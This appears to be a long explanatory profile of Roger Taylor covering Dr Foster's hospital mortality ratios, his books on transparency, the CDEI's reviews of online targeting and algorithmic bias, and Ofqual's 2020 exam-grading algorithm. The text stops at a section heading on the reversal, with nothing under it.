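# Roger Taylor on data ethics and AI governance

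## From hospital ratings to the data ethics centre, 2000 to 2020

Roger Taylor was the first chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which the UK government set up in 2018 to advise it on the use of data and artificial intelligence. He held the post until 2021. From 2017 he also chaired Ofqual, the regulator of school and vocational qualifications in England, which had to abandon its exam-grading algorithm in 2020.

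He came to these jobs from journalism and business. According to the biography in the Pearcey Foundation's *2019 Pearcey Oration* (2019), he worked as a researcher for the Consumers' Association and as a *Financial Times* correspondent in Britain and the US, and co-founded Dr Foster, which used public data to publish independent healthcare ratings. He has also advised the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, according to his King's College London profile, *Roger Taylor*. Many of his later arguments about AI, above all that people should be able to check the systems that make decisions about them, began as arguments about hospitals.

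### Rating hospitals by their deaths

In the 1990s Brian Jarman, a professor at Imperial College London, developed a way to compare death rates between hospitals that treat very different patients. Events in Bristol had shown why this was needed. Children having heart surgery there had died far more often than at comparable units, and officials had done little with the evidence. In 1999 the government still refused to let Jarman name the hospitals in his figures. The next year Taylor and Tim Kelsey, then a journalist at *The Sunday Times*, arranged a meeting with an adviser to the health secretary, and the government gave permission in September 2000. Dr Foster published its first hospital guide in January 2001.

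The guide rested on the hospital standardised mortality ratio. Statisticians estimate each patient's risk of dying from national records, taking account of age, diagnosis, other illnesses, deprivation and the type of admission. The sum of those risks is the number of deaths to expect among that hospital's patients, and the ratio compares it with the number who actually died:

ratio = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × 100

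A hospital at the national average scores 100. The calculation covers 56 groups of diagnoses, which account for about 80% of hospital deaths. Because chance alone moves the figure from year to year, Dr Foster treated a hospital as high or low only if its score fell outside limits around the average that chance would breach about once in 500 times.

Suppose 120 patients die at a hospital where the model predicts 100 deaths. The ratio is 120. Then suppose the clerks who code patients' records mark more of the same patients as terminally ill. The model gives those patients a higher risk of death, the predicted total rises to 125, and the ratio drops to 96. The hospital has gone from 20% above the average to slightly below it, even though the same 120 people died after the same care.

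Something similar happened at Walsall's hospital trust (the NHS organisation that runs local hospitals) in the West Midlands. After a poor rating in 2007, managers found that the trust had been using the code for palliative care too little. They told their coders to correct this, but the coders misread the instruction and used the code too much. The ratio fell, although the trust was making other changes at the same time. The expected figure can also fall, which raises the ratio. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examined a Shropshire trust whose ratio had jumped from 99 to 118 in a year. Charting observed and expected deaths separately showed that observed deaths had held steady, so the jump came from a fall in expected deaths.

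Some researchers wanted to drop the measure altogether. The best-known criticism was Lilford and Pronovost's 2010 *BMJ* article, *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, whose subtitle described the practice as a bad idea that would not go away. According to Time magazine's summary, they argued that adjusting for risk can exaggerate differences between patients instead of removing them, and that the quality of care explains only a small part of the variation in death rates between hospitals. They wanted hospitals to audit treatment instead. *Assessing the quality of hospitals*, a *BMJ* editorial on their article, raised a more basic problem. In districts with few other places for people to die, more of them die in hospital, which makes the hospital's figures look worse.

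Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, tested whether the ratios reflect avoidable deaths. Trained medical reviewers read the case records of patients who had died in 34 English trusts and counted a death as avoidable if they put the chance of avoiding it at 50% or more. The researchers then compared each trust's share of avoidable deaths with its mortality ratio. According to the University of York (2015), they concluded that the ratios do not accurately show how many deaths hospitals could have prevented.

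Neither Jarman nor Taylor had claimed that they did. Taylor held that a high ratio should start an inquiry. The hospital should check its data and coding, then ask whether unusual events, different local services or faults in its care explain the figure. He defended publication, arguing that people could settle how to measure clinical quality only by publishing results and debating them openly.

The strongest evidence for Taylor's side is Mid Staffordshire, a trust where the breakdown in care became a national scandal. Dr Foster's guide of April 2007 gave it a ratio of 127, the fourth worst in the country. Its managers, who had expected about 114, began working on their coding, and the regional health authority commissioned a University of Birmingham study of the ratio, which Lilford co-wrote. But nobody looked hard enough at the wards. The trust had bought Dr Foster's monitoring tool, which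 staff opened 52 times in March 2006 but only about eight times a month over the next two years. Dr Foster also played a small part in the complacency. By Taylor's own account, its representative told the trust before publication that she did not believe it was among the ten highest scorers.

One hospital is not enough to validate a statistic, and after Hogan and colleagues nobody should read the mortality ratio as a count of needless deaths. But the critics' findings do not refute the much weaker claim that a high ratio justifies a visit to the wards. The coding problem makes low ratios less reliable than high ones, since a hospital can lower its ratio by changing its coding without treating anybody better.

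Dr Foster's finances raised a separate doubt. In 2006 the Department of Health, which was responsible for the hospitals the company rated, paid £12 million for a half share in a joint venture called Dr Foster Intelligence. The National Audit Office found the next year that the department had not followed proper procedures and could not show value for money. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee then attacked the department for a lack of openness in its deal with a company that campaigned for transparency. The criticism was directed at the department, not at Taylor personally. But Dr Foster now had the government as a shareholder and sold its monitoring tools to many of the hospitals it ranked.

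### Two books on transparency

Taylor wrote *God Bless the NHS* (2014) after the Mid Staffordshire scandal. He argued that the health service subscribes to a "big lie" that care is equally good everywhere, and that this is one reason staff and families find it so hard to speak up about bad care. Veronica Beechey, a former lead governor of a London hospital trust, reviewed the book at length for openDemocracy.

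Taylor was warier of numbers than his business might suggest. He warned that statistics are easy to manipulate, and that managers come to use them instead of finding out what is happening to patients. Mid Staffordshire's board, for example, knew about its mortality figures and kept asking for more information. Taylor wanted hospitals and regulators to use judgement, draw on several kinds of evidence, and stop looking for one unequivocal measure of success.

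His remedy was to move power to patients. He called the patient the rightful "captain of the team", and he wanted electronic records that combined the files of family doctors, hospitals and social care with what patients recorded about their own lives. Beechey, who has complex medical conditions, found the idea of being her doctors' boss absurd. She was also concerned about privacy and about who would be left out. In Hackney, where she lived, only 1–2% of an older people's group with more than 800 members used the internet or wanted to. She also complained that Taylor wrote about culture and neglected money, even though the board at Mid Staffordshire had cut nursing posts to pursue its financial goals.

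The second book, *Transparency and the Open Society* (Taylor and Kelsey, 2016), is more theoretical. Taylor and Kelsey noted that the evidence for transparency's benefits is mixed, and tried to work out when it helps. Andrew Reid (2017), in *Book review*, quotes their definition, on which an organisation is transparent to the degree that a person it affects can produce evidence of whether it is treating them fairly. On this view, a ministry could publish many documents and stay opaque, because transparency depends on how evenly knowledge is spread between citizens and government. The main danger is information that officials have selected or edited. Taylor and Kelsey therefore wanted more "granular" data, meaning the underlying records instead of summaries. Where the records are too sensitive to release or too hard for most people to read, they wanted charities and other civil society groups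 to interpret them.

Taylor and Kelsey also saw that information is not enough by itself, because people need some leverage over the institution. They admitted that their belief in a minimal point of leverage in every society was perhaps a "faith". Reid doubted that greater public awareness would always lead to real scrutiny. He also noticed a larger gap. Their definition depends on fair treatment, but they never fully explained what fair treatment is, partly because they expected a transparent procedure to settle the terms. The same problem arises with algorithms, since people can have all the data about a system and still disagree about whether it is fair.

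### An adviser on data and AI

The government named Taylor as chair of the CDEI in June 2018, and the Royal Society (2018), which had called for better governance of data, welcomed the appointment. Ministers had two reasons for creating the body, economic benefit and public confidence. The press release *Stellar new board appointed*, from November 2018, cited estimates that AI could be worth up to £232 billion to the UK economy by 2030. Margot James, then a minister, told the industry in *Margot James speech at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit* that the country would unlock those benefits only if it began with ethics and proved the technologies trustworthy.

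The CDEI's job was to find gaps in how the country governed data and AI, set out good practice, and advise the government on policy and regulation. Eleven people joined Taylor on the board for two-year terms. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller, Edwina Dunn from the customer data business, a former chair of the broadcasting regulator Ofcom, the fertility expert Robert Winston and the Bishop of Oxford. The centre's first two projects were reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithms. It formally launched at No 11 Downing Street in March 2019, as Taylor recalled in *Reflections from Roger Taylor* (2021).

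In a late 2018 interview with Computer Weekly, *Roger Taylor, chair, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, Taylor cited BBC research in which most people had a reasonable idea of what AI was and expected it to change their lives enormously, but almost all felt they could do nothing to influence it. If the centre had one objective, he said, it was to give people agency over how these technologies were used. He thought data protection law was a poor tool for this because it deals mainly with individuals protecting themselves. One person's data gives little power, but a company or government gains power by combining the data of millions, and Taylor wanted to settle who should control that power. Society could hold those organisations to account or spread the power more widely. Either way, the resulting decisions needed legitimacy, by which he meant public acceptance of how they were made,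 and even an accurate system can lack that.

He rejected the popular idea that people should simply own their data. In an essay for the Royal Society's *Data ownership, rights and controls*, he wrote that perhaps the only thing experts at a seminar had agreed on was that traditional ownership was inadequate. But he conceded that nobody had a clear alternative, and that those who called for more individual control did not agree on what it meant.

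### The evidence to MPs, February 2019

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), the transcript of Taylor's appearance on 5 February 2019, gives the fullest account of how he meant to run the CDEI. He told the MPs that others had already done a lot of work on principles, and that the CDEI's task was to find out what they meant in practice. Using recruitment software as an example, he asked whether the seller knows how its product behaves, whether the buyer has asked for assurance that it is unbiased and complies with equality law, and whether a regulator has the capacity to check. There could be a weakness at any of these points, and changing the law was only one way to fix it.

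When asked whether the CDEI would raise public awareness, Taylor said its budget was too small to make much difference and he would rather listen to the public. He said a police force that used AI had its own duty to tell people and consult them. The CDEI would use citizen panels, civil society groups and online discussion to find out what the public considered acceptable, and pass those views to the organisations using the technology. He agreed with one MP that online methods would miss people, and added that the people most affected by a system often have the least say before it is introduced.

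Taylor insisted that the CDEI should not become a regulator of AI, because AI would appear in every field and each field already had a regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority, for instance, was responsible for the financial system "whether it is done by humans or machines", and no one could split off the machine part of that duty and give it to another body. The CDEI would look across all fields, identify where regulators were weak and recommend that the government strengthen them. This division is sensible where a strong regulator exists. It was harder to apply to recruitment, where by Taylor's own account employers were already using AI widely to sort CVs, with less scrutiny than similar tools received in criminal justice.

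Taylor said the CDEI would leave very long-term questions alone and work on the short to medium term, where it could see a real risk of harm or a missed opportunity and recommend something that people could act on at once. He did not want to shut systems down merely because the checks on them were imperfect, since older forms of oversight still applied and human decisions had biases of their own. He also did not expect a technical fix for bias, because any test needs some standard of truth to measure against and no data are perfect. He said the algorithms were easier than getting the data right and making sure that those with access to it behaved responsibly.

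The CDEI had £2.5 million for its first 12 months, from about £9 million over three years, and Taylor worked on it two or three days a week. He said it would need more money to cover everything the public might reasonably expect. It could only advise. The Secretary of State had to respond to its recommendations but could reject them. When the MP Darren Jones asked what Taylor could do if a government department refused to cooperate, the answer was that he could only say so publicly. Jones was thinking of academics reviewing a police force's predictive software, who had received documents with almost everything blacked out because the suppliers claimed commercial secrecy. Taylor accepted that the CDEI would have to work with regulators that could demand information, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

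### The argument over statutory footing

The MPs also asked about statutory footing, which would have put the CDEI's existence, remit and independence into an Act of Parliament. It was then an advisory committee inside a government department. Taylor supported the change and hoped for progress early in 2020, but did not think it would make "the blindest bit of difference" in practice, because the board would act independently anyway. He preferred to test the model for a year before asking for powers. He said that if he did ask, the natural first request would be a power to require information.

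That August he gave the Pearcey Oration, an annual lecture in Melbourne, and described institutions that would need much more than the power to advise. According to InnovationAus, he wanted trusted bodies that could find out what data shows but never act on it, and that were separate from the organisations that use data to make decisions about people. They would judge when an algorithm was appropriate and independently check how it performed in real use. No algorithm would be free of bias, but people could expect a thorough investigation of how much there was and whether a different model or different data would reduce it. He thought uncertainty about ethics did little to stop bad conduct and also held back useful work. He also warned against delay, because countries with other values would set the rules if democracies could not agree on how to govern AI.

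The design has much in common with Dr Foster, which could analyse hospitals' data but had no say in running the hospitals. It also depends on data that the CDEI had no right to and that, as Taylor complained in Melbourne, government departments guard too closely.

On 5 February 2020, a year after his evidence to the committee, Taylor spoke to a parliamentary group on data analytics. According to a short summary of the event by Policy Connect (2020), he stressed the importance of statutory footing and called the CDEI a "meta-regulator". He said that a statutory role would also allow it to inquire into various subjects.

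Taylor had supported legislation in principle all along, so this was less of a reversal than it appears. In 2019 he was mostly responding to a concern about independence, and a board with enough courage can be independent without an Act. By 2020 he was talking about what the CDEI would be able to investigate, and courage does not help a board get records that a department or supplier refuses to hand over. The summary does not record whether a particular refusal had changed his mind, but his answer to Jones a year earlier had already made the case for a law.

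## The reviews of online targeting and algorithmic bias, 2019 to 2020

The CDEI published the results of its first two projects in 2020. The review of online targeting came out in February and covered the use of data about people to decide which content, products or adverts each of them sees. The review of algorithmic bias, delayed by the pandemic, followed in November and covered systematic and unfair differences in how automated systems treat groups of people. Both reports are the CDEI's collective work, and the whole board signed the preface to the bias report. Only the foreword to the targeting report, which Taylor signed alone, is a statement in his own name.

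Taylor told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2019 that the targeting work would rely on the Information Commissioner's Office to find out where companies were using people's data. The CDEI could then ask the public about practices that were "totally legal" but that they might still find unacceptable.

### How a feed learns from behaviour

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Online targeting* (2020) describes recommendation systems as a loop. A platform records what someone clicks, watches, likes and shares. The system combines this record with facts about each post, such as its subject, source, age and other people's reactions, to predict how likely the person is to respond. It first shows the posts the person is most likely to respond to, then uses what they do next to improve its predictions.

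Platforms make the prediction in two main ways. Content-based filtering compares items, so someone who has watched two videos about marathon training gets a third. Collaborative filtering compares people, so if Ann, Bob and Carol liked a video and Dan's history resembles theirs, the system shows it to Dan, even if he has never watched anything like it. Some platforms combine the two.

In both methods, the company picks something to maximise, such as clicks or time spent reading, and the system finds whatever increases it. Neither involves a judgement about what is good for Dan, so targeting can do harm with content that looks harmless. One diet video does nothing to most people, but a feed full of them might hurt somebody with an eating disorder.

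Recommendations accounted for 70% of views on YouTube and 35% of purchases on Amazon, according to the companies' own figures. But the CDEI accepted that the evidence of harm was contested. Studies disagreed about whether "filter bubbles" exist, and there was little proof that features designed to keep people online damage their mental health. The platforms held most of the data that could settle these questions.

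### What people thought once they knew

The CDEI and Sciencewise, a publicly funded programme for public dialogue, commissioned research into attitudes to targeting. According to Ipsos MORI's *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* (2020), 147 people took part in discussions in seven places in Great Britain in June and July 2019. The researchers chose 87 to reflect the local adult population in three places. The other 60 came from groups of particular interest, including 16- and 17-year-olds, people in financial difficulty, members of ethnic minorities and people with experience of mental health problems. Participants heard from experts and worked through hypothetical cases, so that the researchers could see how opinions changed as people learned more. The research also included five follow-up interviews and an online survey of about 2,200 people aged 16 to 75.

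Participants started out fairly content. When the researchers asked them to design an online service, every group included some personalisation. They knew that adverts were personalised, but few realised that social media feeds were too. Once they learned how targeting worked, all of them said they were shocked, even those who had called themselves data savvy. They had tended to overestimate what companies collect, for example by assuming that phones listen to conversations, and to underestimate what companies can infer from ordinary data.

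In the survey, 61% wanted an independent regulator to oversee targeting, while 17% preferred self-regulation. Only 36% thought they had meaningful control over targeting, and 33% believed that companies would follow users' settings. Acceptance depended heavily on the purpose, as 82% would accept the NHS targeting people to encourage them to get a flu jab, but 19% would accept a gambling company targeting the people most likely to want to bet.

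Taylor concluded in his foreword that most people "do not want targeting stopped" but want it to be safe and ethical, and want more control over it. He called these desires very reasonable but warned that it might not be possible to meet them.

The workshops are better evidence of what people think after two days of learning than of what the public thinks. In an earlier study for Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the share of people who found advertising technology acceptable fell from 63% to 36% after the researchers explained it. The survey, meanwhile, left out people over 75 and anyone not online, the weakness in online methods that Taylor had conceded to MPs.

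### Rules for systems, not posts

Ministers were already planning a regulator for online harms, and the CDEI wanted it to write a code of practice for the systems that spread content. The CDEI did not propose to ban any kind of targeting. Platforms would document what each system was for, what data it used, how they had weighed its risks to users, and what share of views it produced. The regulator could demand information and give outside experts access to a platform's data for an algorithmic audit, a structured check of a system's behaviour and management against stated criteria. The CDEI modelled this on the Financial Conduct Authority's power to order an expert report on a firm.

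The CDEI reasoned that the risk from a post depends heavily on its distribution. A conspiracy video seen by ten people becomes a much larger problem when a platform shows it to millions, starting with those most likely to believe it. Rules about distribution also seemed less of a threat to free speech than rules about what to delete. Many workshop participants had initially wanted to ban extreme or unreliable content, but support for a ban fell as they discussed who would decide what counted. Rules about distribution can still restrict speech, since a platform that pushes a post to the bottom of every feed all but silences its author. The CDEI therefore wanted the regulator to have a statutory duty to protect freedom of expression and privacy.

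Its most original proposal was that the regulator should be able to compel platforms to give academic researchers access to data. A voluntary scheme, Social Science One, had promised academics Facebook data for studying social media's effect on democracy, but it disappointed them, largely because Facebook withheld essential data it had agreed to provide, citing privacy concerns that the researchers disputed. Under the CDEI's proposal, an independent expert body would judge each project by weighing its value against users' privacy and the platform's commercial interests. Only academics with ethical approval could apply, they would work under secure conditions, and platforms could appeal. The arrangement resembles the independent institutions Taylor had described in Melbourne.

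Platforms would also have to keep public archives of three types of advert:

| Type of advert | What the archive would show besides the advert |
|---|---|
| Political | Who paid and how much, the intended audience, how the targeting worked, who saw it and how they responded |
| Jobs, credit and housing | The age and sex of those who saw it, with figures on who works in the industry |
| Age-restricted products | The age of those who saw it |

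The archive for jobs, credit and housing was meant to expose unintended discrimination. An advertising system that seeks the most responses for a given budget can show a job mainly to men, because women cost more to reach. But the CDEI limited the archive to characteristics that platforms routinely collect, because it reasonably did not want to encourage them to guess their users' ethnicity. As a result, the archive would not reveal the same pattern by race, which is one of the most serious forms of discrimination.

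The proposals on users' control were less developed. The CDEI supported the competition regulator's proposal that platforms should have a duty to design the choices they offer users fairly and to test whether users understand them. It also wanted the government to encourage data intermediaries, organisations that manage access to data on behalf of the people it concerns. An intermediary could apply one set of preferences across many services, or bargain for all its members at once. The CDEI admitted that earlier attempts had had limited success for technical and commercial reasons, and it offered only ideas to explore, such as accreditation and common technical standards. In the foreword, Taylor called the existing tools for consent and preferences "clunky and unsatisfying" and said that more radical solutions were harder to implement.

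### Why deleting race or sex does not remove bias

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) dealt with larger decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan or a job interview. These systems typically use machine learning to build a model from past cases and predict the outcome of new ones. If the past decisions were unfair, the model learns to repeat them. Amazon, for example, tried a recruitment system trained on its existing employees, but dropped it during development when tests showed it consistently rated women's CVs lower. In another company's model, being called Jared was a key sign of a successful applicant.

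The records can also measure the wrong thing. Police data show who was arrested, which is different from who committed a crime. If officers patrol one district more heavily, they make more arrests there. A model trained on those arrests then rates the district as high-risk, and the police send more officers.

Deleting race and sex from the data does not prevent bias, because other information carries much of the same content. Suppose a bank's staff used to refuse many applicants from an ethnic minority, most of whom lived in one postcode. The bank removes ethnicity from its records and trains a model on the old decisions. The model gives new applicants from that postcode lower scores because past applicants from there were usually refused. Postcode has become a proxy, or stand-in, for ethnicity. Length of service can be a proxy for sex in the same way, because women take more career breaks.

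Banning every proxy would not work either, because some are relevant in their own right. A car's engine size is linked to its owner's sex, but it also affects repair costs, so an insurer has a legitimate reason to ask about it. Somebody has to judge whether that reason is good enough. A bank that has deleted ethnicity from its records can no longer check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. The CDEI wanted more organisations to collect such data and keep it separate from the decision itself. Several of those it interviewed believed that data protection law forbade this, but it explicitly allows the use of sensitive data to monitor equality.

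Taylor had made a broader version of this argument that summer in *Using data for the public good* (2020), an article for the Royal Society's blog. "Failure to use data effectively can allow discrimination to go unchecked," he wrote. He accepted that laws protecting individuals from misuse of their data were essential, but thought they did too little to make data available for public benefit. As in Melbourne, he complained that uncertainty was holding back useful work, adding that the CDEI often heard from organisations that wanted to use data well but did not know what good governance looked like. He thought it neither fair nor plausible to expect individuals to judge every proposed use of their data, and wanted trustworthy institutions to take on that responsibility.

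A 1988 case supports Taylor. The Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school guilty of discrimination because its computer program for choosing interviewees was biased against women and people with non-European names. The school had built the program to copy its human selectors, and it matched their decisions 90–95% of the time. The CDEI thought that without the program, probably nobody would ever have proved the selectors' bias. The school still admitted a higher proportion of non-European students than most other London medical schools, which had no program to examine. The case is a good argument for collecting data to check decisions but a much weaker one for letting an algorithm make them. Taylor's phrase "use data effectively" covers both uses.

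### When two measures of fairness conflict

Even perfect data would not determine what is fair. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay it. A lender that could predict this perfectly would approve exactly those people. It would make no mistakes, but it would approve 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B.

Now suppose the lender must approve 50 people from each group. The table shows the best it could do.

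| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved under equal rates | 50 | 50 |
| Refused, though they would repay | 10 | 0 |
| Approved, though they would not repay | 0 | 10 |

The approval rates are now equal, but the lender has made 20 mistakes. Everyone in group B who would repay gets a loan, while one in six of those who would repay in group A is refused. The ten extra borrowers in group B may also suffer, because they take on debts they cannot pay. Better software cannot remove the conflict, because it comes from the difference between 60 and 40.

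In the CDEI's example, a bank might aim to give men and women the same chance of a loan, or to give the same chance to men and women who earn the same. If higher earners are more likely to get loans, it cannot do both, because men earn more on average. Human loan officers can leave the choice between these aims vague, but an algorithm needs an explicit rule.

Which rule is better depends partly on why the groups differ. If group B's lower figure comes from faulty records, correcting the records makes the lender fairer and more accurate. If it comes from low pay caused by past discrimination, the prediction may be quite accurate and still pass the injustice on. The board wrote in its preface that data scientists could not make such choices alone, and that the decisions would be "truly legitimate" only if society accepted them, which was close to what Taylor meant by legitimacy.

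### Four sectors

The CDEI examined recruitment, financial services, policing and local government, and found that their problems differed a good deal.

In recruitment, employers were buying tools for every stage, from placing adverts to scoring video interviews. Human recruitment was already biased. British research had found that applicants from ethnic minorities had to send up to 60% more applications than white applicants to get a positive reply. Recruiters were unusually good at collecting the data needed to check for bias, but they had no British standard to check it against. Many suppliers used the American "four-fifths rule", under which a group's success rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's, but this has no force in UK law. Most companies tested their own products, and only some had the results independently confirmed. Recruitment has no regulator of its own,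 which supports the doubt about leaving AI to each field's existing regulator.

Financial services had the opposite pattern, with a strong regulator and little data on race. Two-thirds of firms answering a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority used machine learning in some form. For credit scoring, most banks kept to simpler statistical models that they could explain to customers. But they generally avoided collecting data on ethnicity and similar characteristics, which limited their ability to test their decisions for bias, and the CDEI could not establish how much bias there was.

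Police forces had few such tools in operation, although 12 of the 43 in England and Wales were using or developing software to predict where crime would happen. The CDEI reported no current evidence that British police algorithms were racially biased. This finding is only mildly reassuring, because there was also little evidence that the algorithms worked, and their data came from a system in which black people were 9.7 times as likely as white people to be stopped and searched. Officers and experts complained of a lack of national guidance, and the CDEI asked the Home Office to decide who was responsible for providing it.

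Nobody knew how many algorithms local councils were using. The Guardian had found that at least 140 of 408 councils had paid for software for tasks such as detecting benefit fraud or identifying children at risk. Researchers at Cardiff University sent councils freedom of information requests, and a fifth of the requests got a late reply or none. Councils had lost £16 billion of funding over a decade and hoped that prediction would save money. But their data were often poor, and identifying more people in need creates more work. Some councils held back from buying a tool because they could not afford to help the people it would identify.

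The CDEI concluded that the UK did not yet need a new regulator or Act of Parliament to deal with algorithmic bias. It wanted existing regulators to enforce equality law and issue clearer guidance, which was consistent with what Taylor had told MPs.

Its most demanding recommendation was a mandatory transparency duty for all public bodies. Whenever an algorithm significantly influenced a significant decision about a person, the body would have to publish the type of algorithm, its reasons for using one, how the algorithm fitted into the wider decision, and what the body had done to ensure fair treatment. By then the summer's exam grades had made algorithms front-page news, but the CDEI's polling suggested that opinion had changed less than the headlines implied. Among people who knew that algorithms supported decisions about them, the share who objected in principle even to a "fair and accurate"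 algorithm rose from 19% before the controversy to 23% in October.

### Criticism and consequences

One of the bias review's three independent advisers criticised it on the day it came out. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020), the adviser praised many of the conclusions but said the report "does not go far enough". The adviser blamed the terms of reference, which were built around "bias", a word that people mainly associate with individual prejudice. The subtitle of the Ada Lovelace Institute's version of the response, *Accountability for algorithms* (2020), described stopping the amplification of historic inequalities as essential.

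The review partly answers the adviser's criticism, because the CDEI looked at whole decisions, including the human part, and recognised that some unfairness can be corrected only by dealing with wider problems in society. But the criticism has some merit when applied to the remedies. All 17 recommendations were directed at government and regulators, many were for guidance or support, and only the one on transparency was for a new mandatory duty.

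The targeting review's effect is harder to establish. The UK government's *Appendix B update on online targeting* states that the CDEI shared its evidence during the review and that this "informed policy development". That documents some influence, but the update claims only that later policies "relate to" the recommendations. The CDEI also submitted the report to the competition regulator's study of online platforms, which shows only that the regulator received its arguments.

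The Online Safety Act of 2023 has much in common with the review. It gave Ofcom the power to demand information from platforms and commission expert reports on them, and it required platforms to consider their algorithms when assessing risks. But the government had announced its plans for an online harms regulator in 2019, before the CDEI reported, so the similarities are weak evidence of influence in either direction. The Act did not create the public advert archives, and it only required Ofcom to study researchers' access to platforms' information. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then allowed ministers to make regulations requiring platforms to give researchers information. The CDEI had proposed something close to this five years earlier, but that alone does not show that the idea came from the review.

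The link is much clearer for transparency. In November 2021 the government published what became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use and why. The CDEI, which had recommended a transparency duty a year earlier, helped to develop it. Its use was voluntary at first. In 2024 the government made it mandatory for central departments, by policy rather than law. Councils and police forces, whose use of algorithms the CDEI had found hard to track, could still choose whether to publish.

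## The exam-grading algorithm and his account of its failure, 2020 to 2021

While the CDEI was finishing its review of bias, Ofqual, which Taylor also chaired, built an algorithm to grade pupils who could not sit their exams. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. Pupils would still receive grades for their GCSEs, which most take at 16, and for their A levels, which universities use to choose students. Williamson directed Ofqual to make sure the grades followed a similar pattern to previous years.

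Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that September that Ofqual's first choice had been to hold exams with pupils sitting apart, and its second to postpone them. Ministers chose calculated grades without consulting Ofqual further. But when the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, asked whether Ofqual had made the decisions about the algorithm, Taylor said it had.

### How the model produced a grade

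For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved, and a ranking of the pupils. The grades were far higher than usual, with 37.7% of A-level entries at A or A* (the top grade), compared with 25.2% in the 2019 exams. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using the grades unadjusted would have penalised pupils whose teachers had been strict.

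The model Ofqual chose kept the teachers' rankings but, for most classes, ignored their grades. Its technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), follows an example school through the calculation:

1. Ofqual took the school's A-level results in the subject over the previous three years. At this school, 6.7% of past pupils had earned an A*.
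2. It compared this year's pupils with those earlier ones. National data show how often pupils with given GCSE results go on to each A-level grade. On that basis, 5.2% of the past pupils and 6.5% of the current ones should have earned an A*, so this year's group looked slightly stronger.
3. It added the difference to the past results, scaled down because only 89% of this year's pupils had GCSE results on record: 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%.
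4. It turned the percentages into places and filled them in rank order. Since 7.9% of 35 pupils is 2.8, the top three got an A*. The next five got an A, and so on down to the pupil ranked last, who got a U, a fail.

Ofqual then gave each pupil a notional mark and moved the national grade boundaries to bring each subject's results close to its national forecast. Moving the boundaries affected pupils near them first.

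Suppose that 20 pupils take history at a school where none of the 60 who took it in the past three years got an A*, and that this year's group has no better GCSE results than those earlier groups. The formula forecasts A*s for 0% of them, so the pupil ranked first gets an A at best, even if her teacher predicted an A*. Perfect GCSE results of her own would not help, because the model used GCSE results only to compare whole groups. If a slightly stronger year raised the forecast to 2%, that would be 0.4 of a pupil, which rounds to zero. Only a large shift in the national boundary at the last stage could have given her the A*.

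Small classes were an exception, because a handful of past results predicts very little. Ofqual measured class size with a harmonic mean, a type of average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers:

size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ current pupils + 0.5 ÷ past pupils)

Pupils got their teachers' grades if the class's adjusted size was below 5, while Ofqual used only the statistical model if it was above 15. Between those sizes, Ofqual combined the two. A class of 8 with 24 past pupils had an adjusted size of 12, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 30%. If the teachers put half the class at A or above and the model predicted 20%, the target for those grades became 29%.

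Because teachers were generous, subjects with many small classes did much better than the forecast:

| Subject | Schools using teachers' grades alone | Schools using statistics alone | Results at A or above, compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72.4% | 2.6% | +19.7 points |
| German | 69.7% | 2.1% | +15.8 points |
| Psychology | 8.3% | 71.2% | +0.5 points |
| Mathematics | 9.1% | 70.9% | +0.4 points |

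### Which pupils lost out

The model lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers in England had submitted, according to *Failing the test*, an article in Prospect magazine. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but one grade is enough to lose a university place. Overall results still rose, with the share of grades at A and above up by 2.4 percentage points.

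Whether the model was biased depends on the comparison. Halfon cited Department for Education figures for grades of C and above, in which the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was 10.42% for pupils from poorer backgrounds and 8.34% for those from better-off ones. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's research director, replied that the final grade was what affected a pupil's life, and that the differences between groups were very similar to those of earlier years. Both can be true, since Halfon was comparing the results with teachers' predictions and Meadows with past exams. The model kept inequality at roughly its usual level, which is a reasonable defence against the charge of adding bias but doesn't address the unfairness to a bright pupil at a weak school who had no chance to be an exception.

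The small-class rule favoured private schools over large sixth-form and further education colleges. Taylor admitted that Ofqual had known this, but argued that private schools would have had an even bigger advantage if everyone had received their teachers' grades. Tom Hunt, an MP on the committee, instead compared the results with the previous year's, as most parents would, and saw that top grades had risen at private schools but not at comprehensives.

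Ofqual also knew that the model would give grades that were too low to some outstanding pupils at schools with poor results. It estimated that about 0.2% of grades were anomalies of this kind, and left them to the appeals process. Taylor said Ofqual's lawyers had advised that correcting them in advance would mean making arbitrary judgements.

The number of wrong grades was much larger than that. Taylor told the MPs that roughly a third of pupils would probably have got a grade one higher or one lower in an exam, and that nobody could tell which pupils they were. Ofqual had tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results. The model came within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, leaving out the smallest classes. Exact matches were much rarer. In *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco*, Gavin Freeguard of the Institute for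 Government, a think tank, drew on Ofqual's analysis to note that the model got one grade in three wrong even in history, its most accurate subject. Ofqual also assumed in this test that teachers would rank their pupils perfectly.

### The reversal

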